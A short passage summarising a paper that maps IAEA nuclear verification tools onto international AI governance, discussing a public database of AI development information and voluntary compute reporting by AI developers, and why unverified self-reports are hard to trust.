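Some nuclear verification methods may still carry over to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. Krawec rates a public database of open information about AI development as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without any developer's consent.

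Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would publish things like summaries of their computing use. The IAEA has a scheme of this kind, in which states report uranium exports and small transactions that their agreements do not cover. But those reports supplement compulsory declarations, and the agency compares them with its own inspections and public information. A developer acting alone would have no compulsory declarations or inspections to help others judge whether its reports were true.
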